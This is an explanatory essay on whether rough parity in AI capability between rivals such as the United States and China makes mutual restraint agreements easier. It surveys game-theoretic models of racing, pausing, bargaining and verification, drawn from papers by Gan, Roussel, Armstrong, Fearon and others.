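# Does rough parity in AI capability make mutual restraint agreements easier?

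## What counts as parity and what counts as restraint

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they and their governments compete for the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Leaders of several rival companies voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a theoretical study of two competing firms, identifies one obstacle to slowing down. Each firm may reason that if it slows down, its rival will press ahead. Governments have the same worry about each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which objected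 that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Suppose two such rivals are level. Each fears what the race may bring and would stop if the other did, but neither will stop alone. Researchers reach opposite conclusions about whether it is easier for them to agree to stop than it would be if one were well ahead, partly because they mean different things by "level", "stopping" and "easier".

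### Measures of parity

Parity here means that no rival can count on reaching the decisive capability first. A capability is decisive if it gives its owner a large enough lead to impose terms on the rival. The definition is based on what rivals can expect, because they have to choose between racing and stopping before anyone knows who would win. It does not require equal test scores or equal numbers of chips.

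Several measurable things inform that expectation, including the best model each side has, the computing power it owns, and how fast its research improves its models. The date on which each side would reach some milestone comes closest to the definition, but it has to be estimated and is the hardest to observe.

Rivals can be level on one of these measures and far apart on another. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American and Chinese models differed by only 2.7 percent in performance, whereas Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold. The gap between models also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures it in time and finds that Chinese models have trailed American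 ones by seven months on average since 2023.

A country with far less computing power can stay close to the leader because it can learn much of what it needs from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this flow of knowledge between two countries and calls it diffusion. In its main scenario, the follower is six months behind and draws 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. The follower's own research amounts to what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce. These are scenario numbers, not estimates for any real country, but they show how two countries can have similarly capable models despite a very large gap in their means of making them.

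They also show why a lead needs two measurements. The **raw lead** is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The **catch-up time** is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. The two differ in Gan's model, though they would be equal in a footrace between equally fast runners.

Let G be the gap in capability when the leader stops. Each month, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, a, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it was advancing by a + δG per month, so the raw lead is G/(a + δG) months. After the leader stops, the follower slows down because it has less and less left to copy. It catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months. If diffusion supplied about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start, catching up takes twice the raw lead,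 so a leader six months ahead could stop for a year before the follower caught up.

If the raw lead stays at six months but the follower has the leader's computing power and gets no help from diffusion, Gan's catch-up time falls to 4.4 months, because the follower has more computing power than the leader had when it made the same progress. Anyone who compared only the models would see the same six-month lead in both cases.

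The country with the more capable AI at a given time may not be the one expected to reach the final milestone first. In one of Gan's simulations, both countries agree to a 36-month pause, but the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the full term. The follower overtakes the leader but is still second to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because once ahead it has nobody to learn from and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The follower has gained from cheating only if being ahead for a while is valuable in itself.

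Outsiders see only what a developer releases, so a firm that looks level with its rivals may secretly be ahead. For this reason, Fudenberg and Koh treat the delay between building a capability and deploying it as a separate strategic variable. Formal models mostly have to simplify how they measure parity. Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and gross domestic product into a single gap, where zero is perfect parity, while Fudenberg and Koh compare only accumulated capability. A result that holds "at parity" in one model therefore may not hold in the other.

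### Restraint, alone and by agreement

Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping without a promise from the rival to do the same. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, proposes rules of this kind that the US government could impose on American companies whatever China does. In a mutual restraint agreement, each party accepts limits on condition that the others accept them too. Most people who want to stop AI development altogether want the mutual kind. For example, Astral Codex Ten quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign.

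Some arrangements fall between these. The AI Futures Project would let the United States respond in kind if China adopted similar rules and loosen its own if China sped up, which makes the restraint conditional without any agreement. Two governments may also restrain their companies at the same time for reasons of their own. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the most important decisions to be made within the two countries rather than between them, guided by national and political self-interest. Such parallel steps can look like an agreement even though neither side has promised anything and either can stop when its domestic reasons no longer apply.

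Agreements themselves come in three main forms.

- **A pause** stops the improvement of the most capable systems for a time. The best-known current example is Plan A, also from the AI Futures Project, which Semafor describes as a temporary halt to frontier research by the United States and China together. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.
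- **A capability limit** sets a level that nobody may pass. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supplies draft treaty text for postponing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until developers can build it safely, potentially for decades. A narrower limit would apply only to the AI systems that do AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
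- **A shared safety standard** lets development continue as long as each party meets the same test. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk per month, judged by outside assessors. The policy institute IFP recommends a more modest start, with the United States and China jointly writing guidelines for managing the risks of rapid capability growth.

The form of restraint affects parity as well as safety. A pause that both sides obey preserves the gap that existed when it began. A capability limit allows the follower to keep working until it reaches the limit, so it tends to create parity. A safety standard does not determine who leads, and a developer that can meet it easily may pull ahead while fully complying.

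### Four outcomes, two games

Under any agreement to stop, one party might attempt a **breakout**, a secret advance meant to gain a decisive position before the others respond. The **response window** is the time the others have to discover and answer a breakout before it succeeds. The race resumes if they answer in time; otherwise, the party that broke out has moved ahead while the others stood still.

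Each side faces four possible outcomes: it races alone, both pause, both race, or its rival races alone. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to a country and strategic control over its rival is worth a further 4, which the two split equally if both race or both pause. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The probability of a catastrophe that wipes out both kinds of value is 10 percent if neither races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. Gan chose these values for illustration, and only their order matters for what follows. The last column of the table gives the payoffs if the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whether one country races or both do.

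| Outcome for one country | Its choice | Rival's choice | Payoff in Gan's example | Payoff if one racer is as dangerous as two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered breakout | race | pause | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Mutual restraint | pause | pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mutual racing | race | race | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | pause | race | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Gan's own figures fit the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. A country gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing if its rival pauses, and 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing if its rival races. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by both pausing. Trust does not help, because a country that was certain its rival would pause would still do better by racing.

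In the last column the top two outcomes have changed places, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. As Fortune (2026) explains in an essay applying the story to the United States and China, the game has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither party would want to change by itself. In one, everyone hunts the stag, and in the other, everyone settles for rabbits. Here a country does best by pausing if it expects the other to pause (2.5 against 2.2), and by racing if it expects the other to race (1.0 against 0.4).

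*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a general rule that a side should cooperate if the expected value of cooperating, weighted by the chance that the other side will too, exceeds the expected value of defecting. With the numbers in the last column, a side must be more than two-thirds confident that the other will cooperate. With Gan's original numbers, no degree of confidence is enough.

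Rivals in a Stag Hunt need evidence that the other side is stopping, and a way to stop together. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that evidence changes nothing unless penalties, early detection or a credible threat to resume the race also make cheating less profitable. Askell and colleagues observe that every change of payoffs that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve the Stag Hunt, but the reverse is not true. They add that when the same parties meet repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can give a Prisoner's Dilemma something like the payoffs of a Stag Hunt.

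Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the case for racing relies on the Prisoner's Dilemma. They reject that model because they think the case overrates the gains from racing and underrates the dangers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. If that is right, a shared safety standard would be easier to agree on than a pause, but the classification was the benchmark designers' choice and not a finding about states.

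The table suggests that much depends on how dangerous the rivals think the technology is. With the other figures unchanged, the order flips once the chance of catastrophe from a single racer passes 34 percent. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division in a much richer model, where two firms adjust their speed continuously and the danger grows as capability outruns safety. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from a tied start is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels racing no longer is. A change in the rivals' estimate of the danger could therefore put them in a different game even if the gap between them stayed the same.

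### Wanting, settling and keeping an agreement

"Easier" covers three questions, and parity need not affect them in the same way.

The parties want an agreement if each prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. Both columns of the table assume they do, but this isn't guaranteed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player earns 2 per round if both develop unsafely but only 1 if both develop safely. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, and on those payoffs alone the players have nothing to negotiate. Over the whole race, both players gain from playing safe only if the risk that builds up from unsafe play can exceed about 13 percent.

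Two governments may both prefer some pause to none and still fail to agree on when it starts, how long it lasts, what inspectors may see and where each side stands when it ends. The last term is hard to settle when one side leads. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an arrangement that leaves it permanently in second place. Formal models tend to leave out this negotiation. In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses, with everything else already fixed.

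Whether the parties can keep an agreement depends on how much a breakout would gain, how long the response window is, and how good verification is, meaning the inspections, records and intelligence by which each party checks on the others. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint, and could gain another 0.7 by cheating if the other doesn't respond. Parity might raise both figures, because a rival with little hope of winning outright has more to gain from a truce, but also more to gain from breaking it if a small advance would put it ahead.

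Writers disagree mostly about which of those effects is larger. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. Askell and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues expect close rivals to find restraint harder, and Gan finds that an agreement between near equals needs more monitoring and runs out sooner. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favors a larger American lead, to allow more time for managing the risks and to give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

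## The view that parity makes agreement easier

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that matched o1, a recent model from the American developer OpenAI. Many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Two months later, Goldstein and Salib argued instead that if China had caught up, both countries should race less. They doubted that it had, since OpenAI had already announced a stronger model.

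### The footrace

Goldstein and Salib begin their argument with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner with half a mile to go, against an opponent with the full ten, may sensibly run. If both start at the beginning, each faces a serious chance of death. They should still "run like mad" if they can only win or lose. But if they can agree to cancel the race, so that neither gets the money and neither dies, Goldstein and Salib think canceling is obviously the best choice.

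As a leader's advantage shrinks, its chance of losing rises, which lowers the average return from racing. The outcome also becomes less certain, which a risk-averse country dislikes even when the average return is acceptable.

In a simple model, two runners agree most readily to cancel a race when they are evenly matched. Suppose winning is worth 1, cancelling 0 and losing −L. A runner whose chance of winning is p expects p − (1 − p)L from the race, and prefers to cancel if p is below L/(1 + L). If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, a runner prefers to cancel at any chance below 80 percent. Both runners have to agree, so the outcome depends on the one more likely to win, whose chance is lowest when the two are level. At exact parity, both prefer to cancel if losing is even slightly worse than winning is good. If one runner has a 95 percent chance, losing must be more than 19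 times as bad as winning is good before that runner prefers to cancel.

Parity also makes runners more willing to risk being cheated. Suppose that a runner who stops while the other secretly keeps going is certain to lose, and that both care almost only about not losing. A runner with even odds of winning has a 50 percent chance of losing by racing, and so will stop if the chance of being cheated is below 50 percent. For a runner with a 90 percent chance of winning, that threshold falls to 10 percent.

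This view assumes that rivals fear defeat and believe they have a way out of the race. If they see no way out, fear of defeat makes agreement harder. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning, based on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", that officials who regard falling behind as unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

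Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory rather than a pause. It would have an American and a Chinese chief executive, and the two governments would control it equally and take equal shares of its profits as tax revenue. Both countries would receive the most powerful systems at the same time. This would remove much of the fear of domination, but it would not by itself slow AI development, so it does less for people whose main worry is that the technology will escape control.

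Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition is not a race. They say that it has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings little reward because knowledge leaks. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, yet DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 appeared. Arbel and Tokson allow that AI systems able to improve themselves might make a lead last, but they doubt that the gains would compound fast enough. If they are right, falling behind is not fatal, which weakens both the main reason for racing and Goldstein and Salib's main reason for a truce. A truce would not necessarily become harder to reach, because each side would also be giving up less. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI has no fixed finish line, but they reply that extra effort gains the least when rivals are nearly tied.

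### A danger that both sides share

Unlike the footrace, which is dangerous only for the loser, an AI race could also end badly for the winner. Two other arguments for mutual restraint start from this possibility.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, at a cost of C to both states. Winning after a pause carries no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If both pause, each state's chance of eventually winning stays the same. They call C a public cost in *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter account of the same work from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. An uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its developer as much as the adversary, whereas a nuclear warhead mainly harms the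 adversary.

One case in the model is a contest between informed enemies, where the loser gets nothing and a small advantage in capability matters a lot. If the two states are equally capable, each has a 50 percent chance of winning under a mutual pause. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, which includes a 70 percent chance of a safe win and a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. By the model's formulas, the 20-point gain in the chance of a safe win stops being worth the risk of catastrophe when C reaches about 1.6.

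Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning. The follower can raise its own chance from 10 to 33 percent by racing, and only 5 points of that end in catastrophe. It gains almost as much as an evenly matched rival would, at less than half the risk, so it will pause only if C is at least about 3.7. The leader is willing to pause anyway, because it is already so likely to win that the loss of safety from racing would outweigh the gain in speed.

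A mutual pause therefore becomes stable at a lower level of danger when the rivals are equally capable. In the model, this is compatible with Roussel and colleagues' remark that racing dominates near parity, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest. When C is below 1.6, each of two equal states races whatever the other does, while a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would pause if the follower did. But a pause fails if either side refuses it, and the follower in an uneven race needs a higher level of danger before it will pause than either of two equal rivals does.

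Evenly matched states also need more trust than unequal ones. For any C between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a Stag Hunt, where mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable. When one state has 90 percent odds and C is above 3.7, the leader prefers to pause whatever the follower does, and the follower prefers to join it, so a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

The result depends mainly on C, and parity is one of several factors that change how large C has to be. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the required C for evenly matched rivals falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence has about the same effect.

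Nobody has measured the value governments assign to C. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, and cite expert statements, new government safety institutes and opinion polls, including one in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. This evidence shows growing concern, mostly in the West, but not that leaders in Washington or Beijing think losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The KU Leuven essay concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm.

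*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from the assumptions of people who want to race. It assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this and care above all about their survival. If so, a rival would see such a project as a threat to its existence and might go to war to stop it. AI that improved fast enough to overpower every army would probably also improve too fast for its developers to control. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own country's democracy.

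Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals are in a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. They infer that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

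Another of their examples requires much more trust. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Counting the risk of war would lower that threshold, but the trust a state needs could plausibly fall anywhere between these two examples, depending on how dangerous it thinks racing is.

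Katzke and Futerman's argument does not require the rivals to be evenly matched, and they treat a close race mainly as a hazard. A follower that still hopes to win has less reason to attack the leader's data centers, but to sustain that hope, the race would have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

### Equal terms and unequal terms

Parity matters less for governments than for the two runners in the footrace, because the runners can only cancel the race or run it, while governments can also bargain over who gets what.

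Let the prize be worth 1, p be country A's chance of winning it, and d be each country's loss from the expense and danger of racing. A expects p − d from racing, and country B expects 1 − p − d. If an agreement gives A a share s and B the rest, A accepts when s is at least p − d, and B accepts when s is at most p + d. Any share between those two figures leaves both better off than racing.

| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both accept if d = 0.1 | Shares for A that both accept if d = 0.3 |
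|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

When d is 0.1, an equal split works only if A's chance, p, is between 0.4 and 0.6. If p is 0.8, a deal is still possible, but A must get at least 0.7. The range of possible deals is 2d wide at every p, except where it is cut off at 0 or 1. Parity puts equal terms inside that range but doesn't widen it. Greater danger (a higher d) does widen it. When d is 0.3, even a country with a 0.8 chance would accept half.

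This reasoning comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when fighting harms both. In his example, two states must divide $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If the states are risk-averse, they prefer a wider range of splits to fighting, including some even when fighting costs nothing.

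Fearon assumes that the parties can divide whatever they are contesting. Governments cannot divide a decisive lead, but they can divide revenue or voting rights in a joint laboratory, pay each other, or make concessions on trade or territory. Fearon thinks most international disputes allow such arrangements in principle, and that domestic politics is often the reason leaders fail to find one. Arms treaties have sometimes set unequal limits. But if politics rules out everything except identical obligations with identical benefits, rivals will agree only if they are close to level or the danger is large.

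The current division of benefits also matters. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, modeled two states that bargain over changing the existing order. The probability of war depended on the mismatch between the current division of benefits and the division each state expected force to produce. Parity of power matches the current division when each side already has about half. But if A holds 0.7 of the benefits and B has just caught up in power, B has only 0.3. With d at 0.1, it expects 0.4 from racing, so it will insist on a change. A follower that has just caught up may therefore be harder to satisfy than when it was behind.

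Scholars of war have debated for decades whether an even balance of power or a clear imbalance keeps the peace. Powell noted that empirical studies of the question had produced contradictory results, and *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article on the causes of military disputes, still finds no consensus.

### When each side expects to win

The table assumes that A and B agree on p. Suppose that they are in fact level, but each believes its own chance of winning is 0.7. With d at 0.1, neither will accept less than 0.6. Their minimum demands add up to 1.2, but there is only 1 to share, so they race.

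In general, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1 + 2d. Here they add up to 1.4, and the limit is 1.2. If d were 0.2, the only possible deal would be an equal split. If d were 0.3, each side would settle for 0.4, leaving some room to bargain again. So rivals can disagree about who would win the race and still make a deal, if both fear the race enough.

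Overconfidence weakens the footrace argument in a similar way. Two evenly matched runners who each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning will still cancel the race if losing is four times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only twice as bad, they will cancel only when they believe their chances are below 67 percent, so both run.

Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information would reach the same estimate. They disagree because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Both would gain from sharing this information and reaching an agreement, but neither can trust what the other says. A state that wants better terms has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and one that fears attack may have a reason to hide it.

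Parity is especially hard to judge in AI. Unlike planes or missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. Two countries could therefore be level without either believing it, and the argument that parity makes agreement easier depends on their believing it.

A country can also misjudge whether its rival is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public statements or behavior to suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they worry that American talk of a race could push China into trying. If they are right, the United States could slow down without offering China anything in return for restraint, and the capability gap between the two countries would matter less than whether China changed its aims.

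### Keeping the balance in place

An AI agreement may not preserve parity, because the balance of capability can shift after the parties sign. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

Suppose that A and B are evenly matched today and could split the prize equally, with d at 0.1. Both foresee that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.8 next year, perhaps because the agreement limits computing power and A has better researchers. A will then demand at least 0.7, leaving B at most 0.3. B can expect 0.4 by racing now, so it races. Both would have preferred an equal split that lasted, but A cannot commit to one.

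An agreement that froze every source of advantage would solve this. Limits on today's largest computers might work for a while, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would instead let AI advance and give both countries the results. It would keep them level only as long as it had the best systems in the world, and each country would worry that the other was secretly building better ones. Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful systems will probably need facilities too large to hide. They cite New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, as a precedent for mutual inspection, though they acknowledge that its verification arrangements broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

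## The view that a close race makes agreement harder

Rivals who agree to restrain AI development keep their laboratories and could secretly speed up again, unlike the two runners in the footrace, who can cancel it and go home. The closer the rivals are, the less secret progress either needs to get ahead. Askell and colleagues therefore expect close front-runners to find cooperation harder. Each has more to gain by cheating, and each trusts the other less because it knows its rival has the same incentive.

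Askell and colleagues were writing about companies. They used "cooperation" to mean that each company maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety while competing, which is closer to a shared safety standard than to a pause. They also assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If latecomers do as well by copying the leader, as sometimes happens in other industries, companies have less reason to neglect safety and the argument is much weaker.

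### Which incentives closeness changes

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, but they connect the closeness of the race with only two of them, trust and advantage. The other entries in the last column of the table are inferences from their definitions of the factors.

| Factor | Cooperation is easier when | Likely effect of a close race |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | each side is confident that the other will cooperate | harmful |
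| Shared upside | both gain a lot if both cooperate | unclear |
| Low exposure | a side loses little if it cooperates and the other doesn't | harmful, since neither has a lead to fall back on |
| Low advantage | a side gains little by defecting while the other cooperates | harmful |
| Shared downside | both lose a lot if both defect | helpful, if close rivals race more recklessly |

In the earlier Stag Hunt example, a country had to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival would pause, because by pausing it gained 0.3 if the rival paused and lost 0.6 if the rival raced. If closeness raises the payoff from racing alone from 2.2 to 2.4, the required confidence rises to 86 percent. If that payoff passes the 2.5 that each country gets when both pause, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. If closeness instead leaves a country that pauses alone more exposed, lowering its payoff from 0.4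 to 0.1, the required confidence rises to 75 percent. But if closeness instead lowers the payoff from mutual racing from 1.0 to 0.7, the required confidence falls to 50 percent. Whether a close race makes agreement easier or harder therefore depends on which payoffs it changes most.

Askell and colleagues point out that when a company visibly trusts its rival less, the rival has a reason to trust it less in return, and that trust can build up in the same way. Two close rivals with nearly identical incentives could therefore end up either trusting or distrusting each other because of small differences in how they began.

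### Trading safety for speed

For support, Askell and colleagues cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

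A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by setting its safety just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower therefore prefers to overtake whenever e × s is greater than Δ. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, the point at which the follower no longer gains by undercutting it.

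When e is 0.8, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance rises to 87.5 percent. A leader that is at least 0.8 ahead takes every precaution, and two teams that are exactly level take none.

This result concerns how rivals behave without an agreement. One can also use the same payoffs to work out what an agreement would be worth, although Armstrong and colleagues do not. If both teams promise full safety and keep the promise, the leader wins and nothing goes wrong. But the follower could win instead by secretly lowering its safety by slightly more than the gap.

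| Leader's lead (e = 0.8) | Leader's payoff: racing / agreement | Follower's payoff: racing / agreement | Follower's payoff if it cheats unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 / 1 | 0.025 / 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.875 / 1 | 0.175 / 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both teams gain more from an agreement when the lead is small, because a close race would have been so dangerous. The follower's gain from cheating grows in the same proportion. At every lead in the table, cheating would bring the follower an additional gain four times as large as its gain from the agreement. That ratio depends only on enmity (e), and it falls to one when e is 0.5.

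Close rivals nevertheless need stronger enforcement because they gain more by cheating. An expected penalty of 0.5 would deter a follower that is 0.4 behind, which gains 0.4 by cheating, but not one that is 0.1 behind, which gains 0.7. Gan's finding that near equals need more monitoring fits this pattern.

Adding teams to the race tends to bring the front-runners closer together. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a fixed range, with every value equally likely. The gap between the best two teams averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. The next table applies their formulas with enmity at its maximum and a range of 2, which is twice what a team could add to its score by abandoning safety altogether.

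| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams cannot tell how close it is, because each then has little reason to think that a small cut in safety would win it. A team that made the cut would bear the extra risk whenever it won, even when it would have won anyway. When two teams can see that they are nearly level, each knows that a small cut could decide the outcome. Halving the enmity between two teams that know everything also lowers the chance of disaster, from 42 to 23 percent.

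Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only briefly, as a way for teams to escape a particularly dangerous race. Their example is a race in which capability matters little compared with risk-taking. In such a race, the gaps in capability between teams are small compared with what a team could gain by cutting corners. Their model therefore supports the claim that close races are dangerous, and they treat that danger as a reason to seek an agreement, but they do not examine whether the teams could keep one.

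### What rivals learn about each other

The higher score always wins in that model, so even a tiny lead is decisive. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the trade-off between safety and speed but adds luck. In its model, two states race to build a dangerous new military technology, and the state with the better net performance is more likely to win.

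How much a lead improves a state's chance of winning depends on a parameter called decisiveness, m. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by k, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20. Decisiveness is low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a project's remaining steps are well understood.

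When decisiveness is low, even closely matched rivals behave safely, because giving up safety adds little to their chance of winning. The race generally becomes more dangerous as decisiveness rises. Closeness is therefore a problem mainly when a small lead is likely to decide who wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a weapon ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take to build. It then spent heavily on the project and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, gave safety less weight.

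Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. A state that learns it is far ahead or far behind has little reason to cut corners, since doing so would hardly change the result, but one that learns the race is close has a reason to take more risks. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

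Their historical cases are less persuasive than the model. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite program that he had allowed to drift. Their example of a small gap kept secret is South Africa's hidden nuclear weapons program, which did not set off a race. But South Africa was far behind both superpowers, so the case is weak evidence about close rivals. Secrecy could also make a race worse. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built quickly in response, reaching 40 missiles by 1961, when the Soviet Union had four.

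These findings create a difficulty for arms control between equals, because the inspections that can make an agreement possible also show each side how advanced the other is. Two states that open their laboratories, discover that they are level and then fail to agree might race harder than if they had stayed ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues also recognize, however, that secrecy about capabilities can prevent rivals from building the trust that an agreement needs. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research, but they expect information to play a different role there, since each state could make its restraint depend on what it saw the other do.

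Another of their results is more directly relevant to AI. If the loser's work can also cause a disaster, both states take less care. Being careful slows a state down, but that state receives only part of the benefit, so the race is more dangerous than one in which only the winner's technology poses a risk.

Smaller gaps are more dangerous in some models but not in others. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which the race unfolds over time. In that model, a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. If the United States and China regard each other's victory as a disaster, the model would imply that a smaller gap is safer, the opposite of what Armstrong's model implies.

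### Weapons research and the timing of treaties

*Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1998) analyzes how a country's position in a race for a new weapon affects its research effort and its interest in a treaty. Countries tend to spend most on developing a weapon when they are technologically level. The leader spends more than the follower, but both increase their efforts as the follower catches up.

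The stakes explain some of this. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program the United States began in the early 1980s. If it had succeeded, it might have made Soviet nuclear forces much less useful and left the United States dominant. When one invention could do that, a country level with its rival has a great deal to win or lose by a little extra research.

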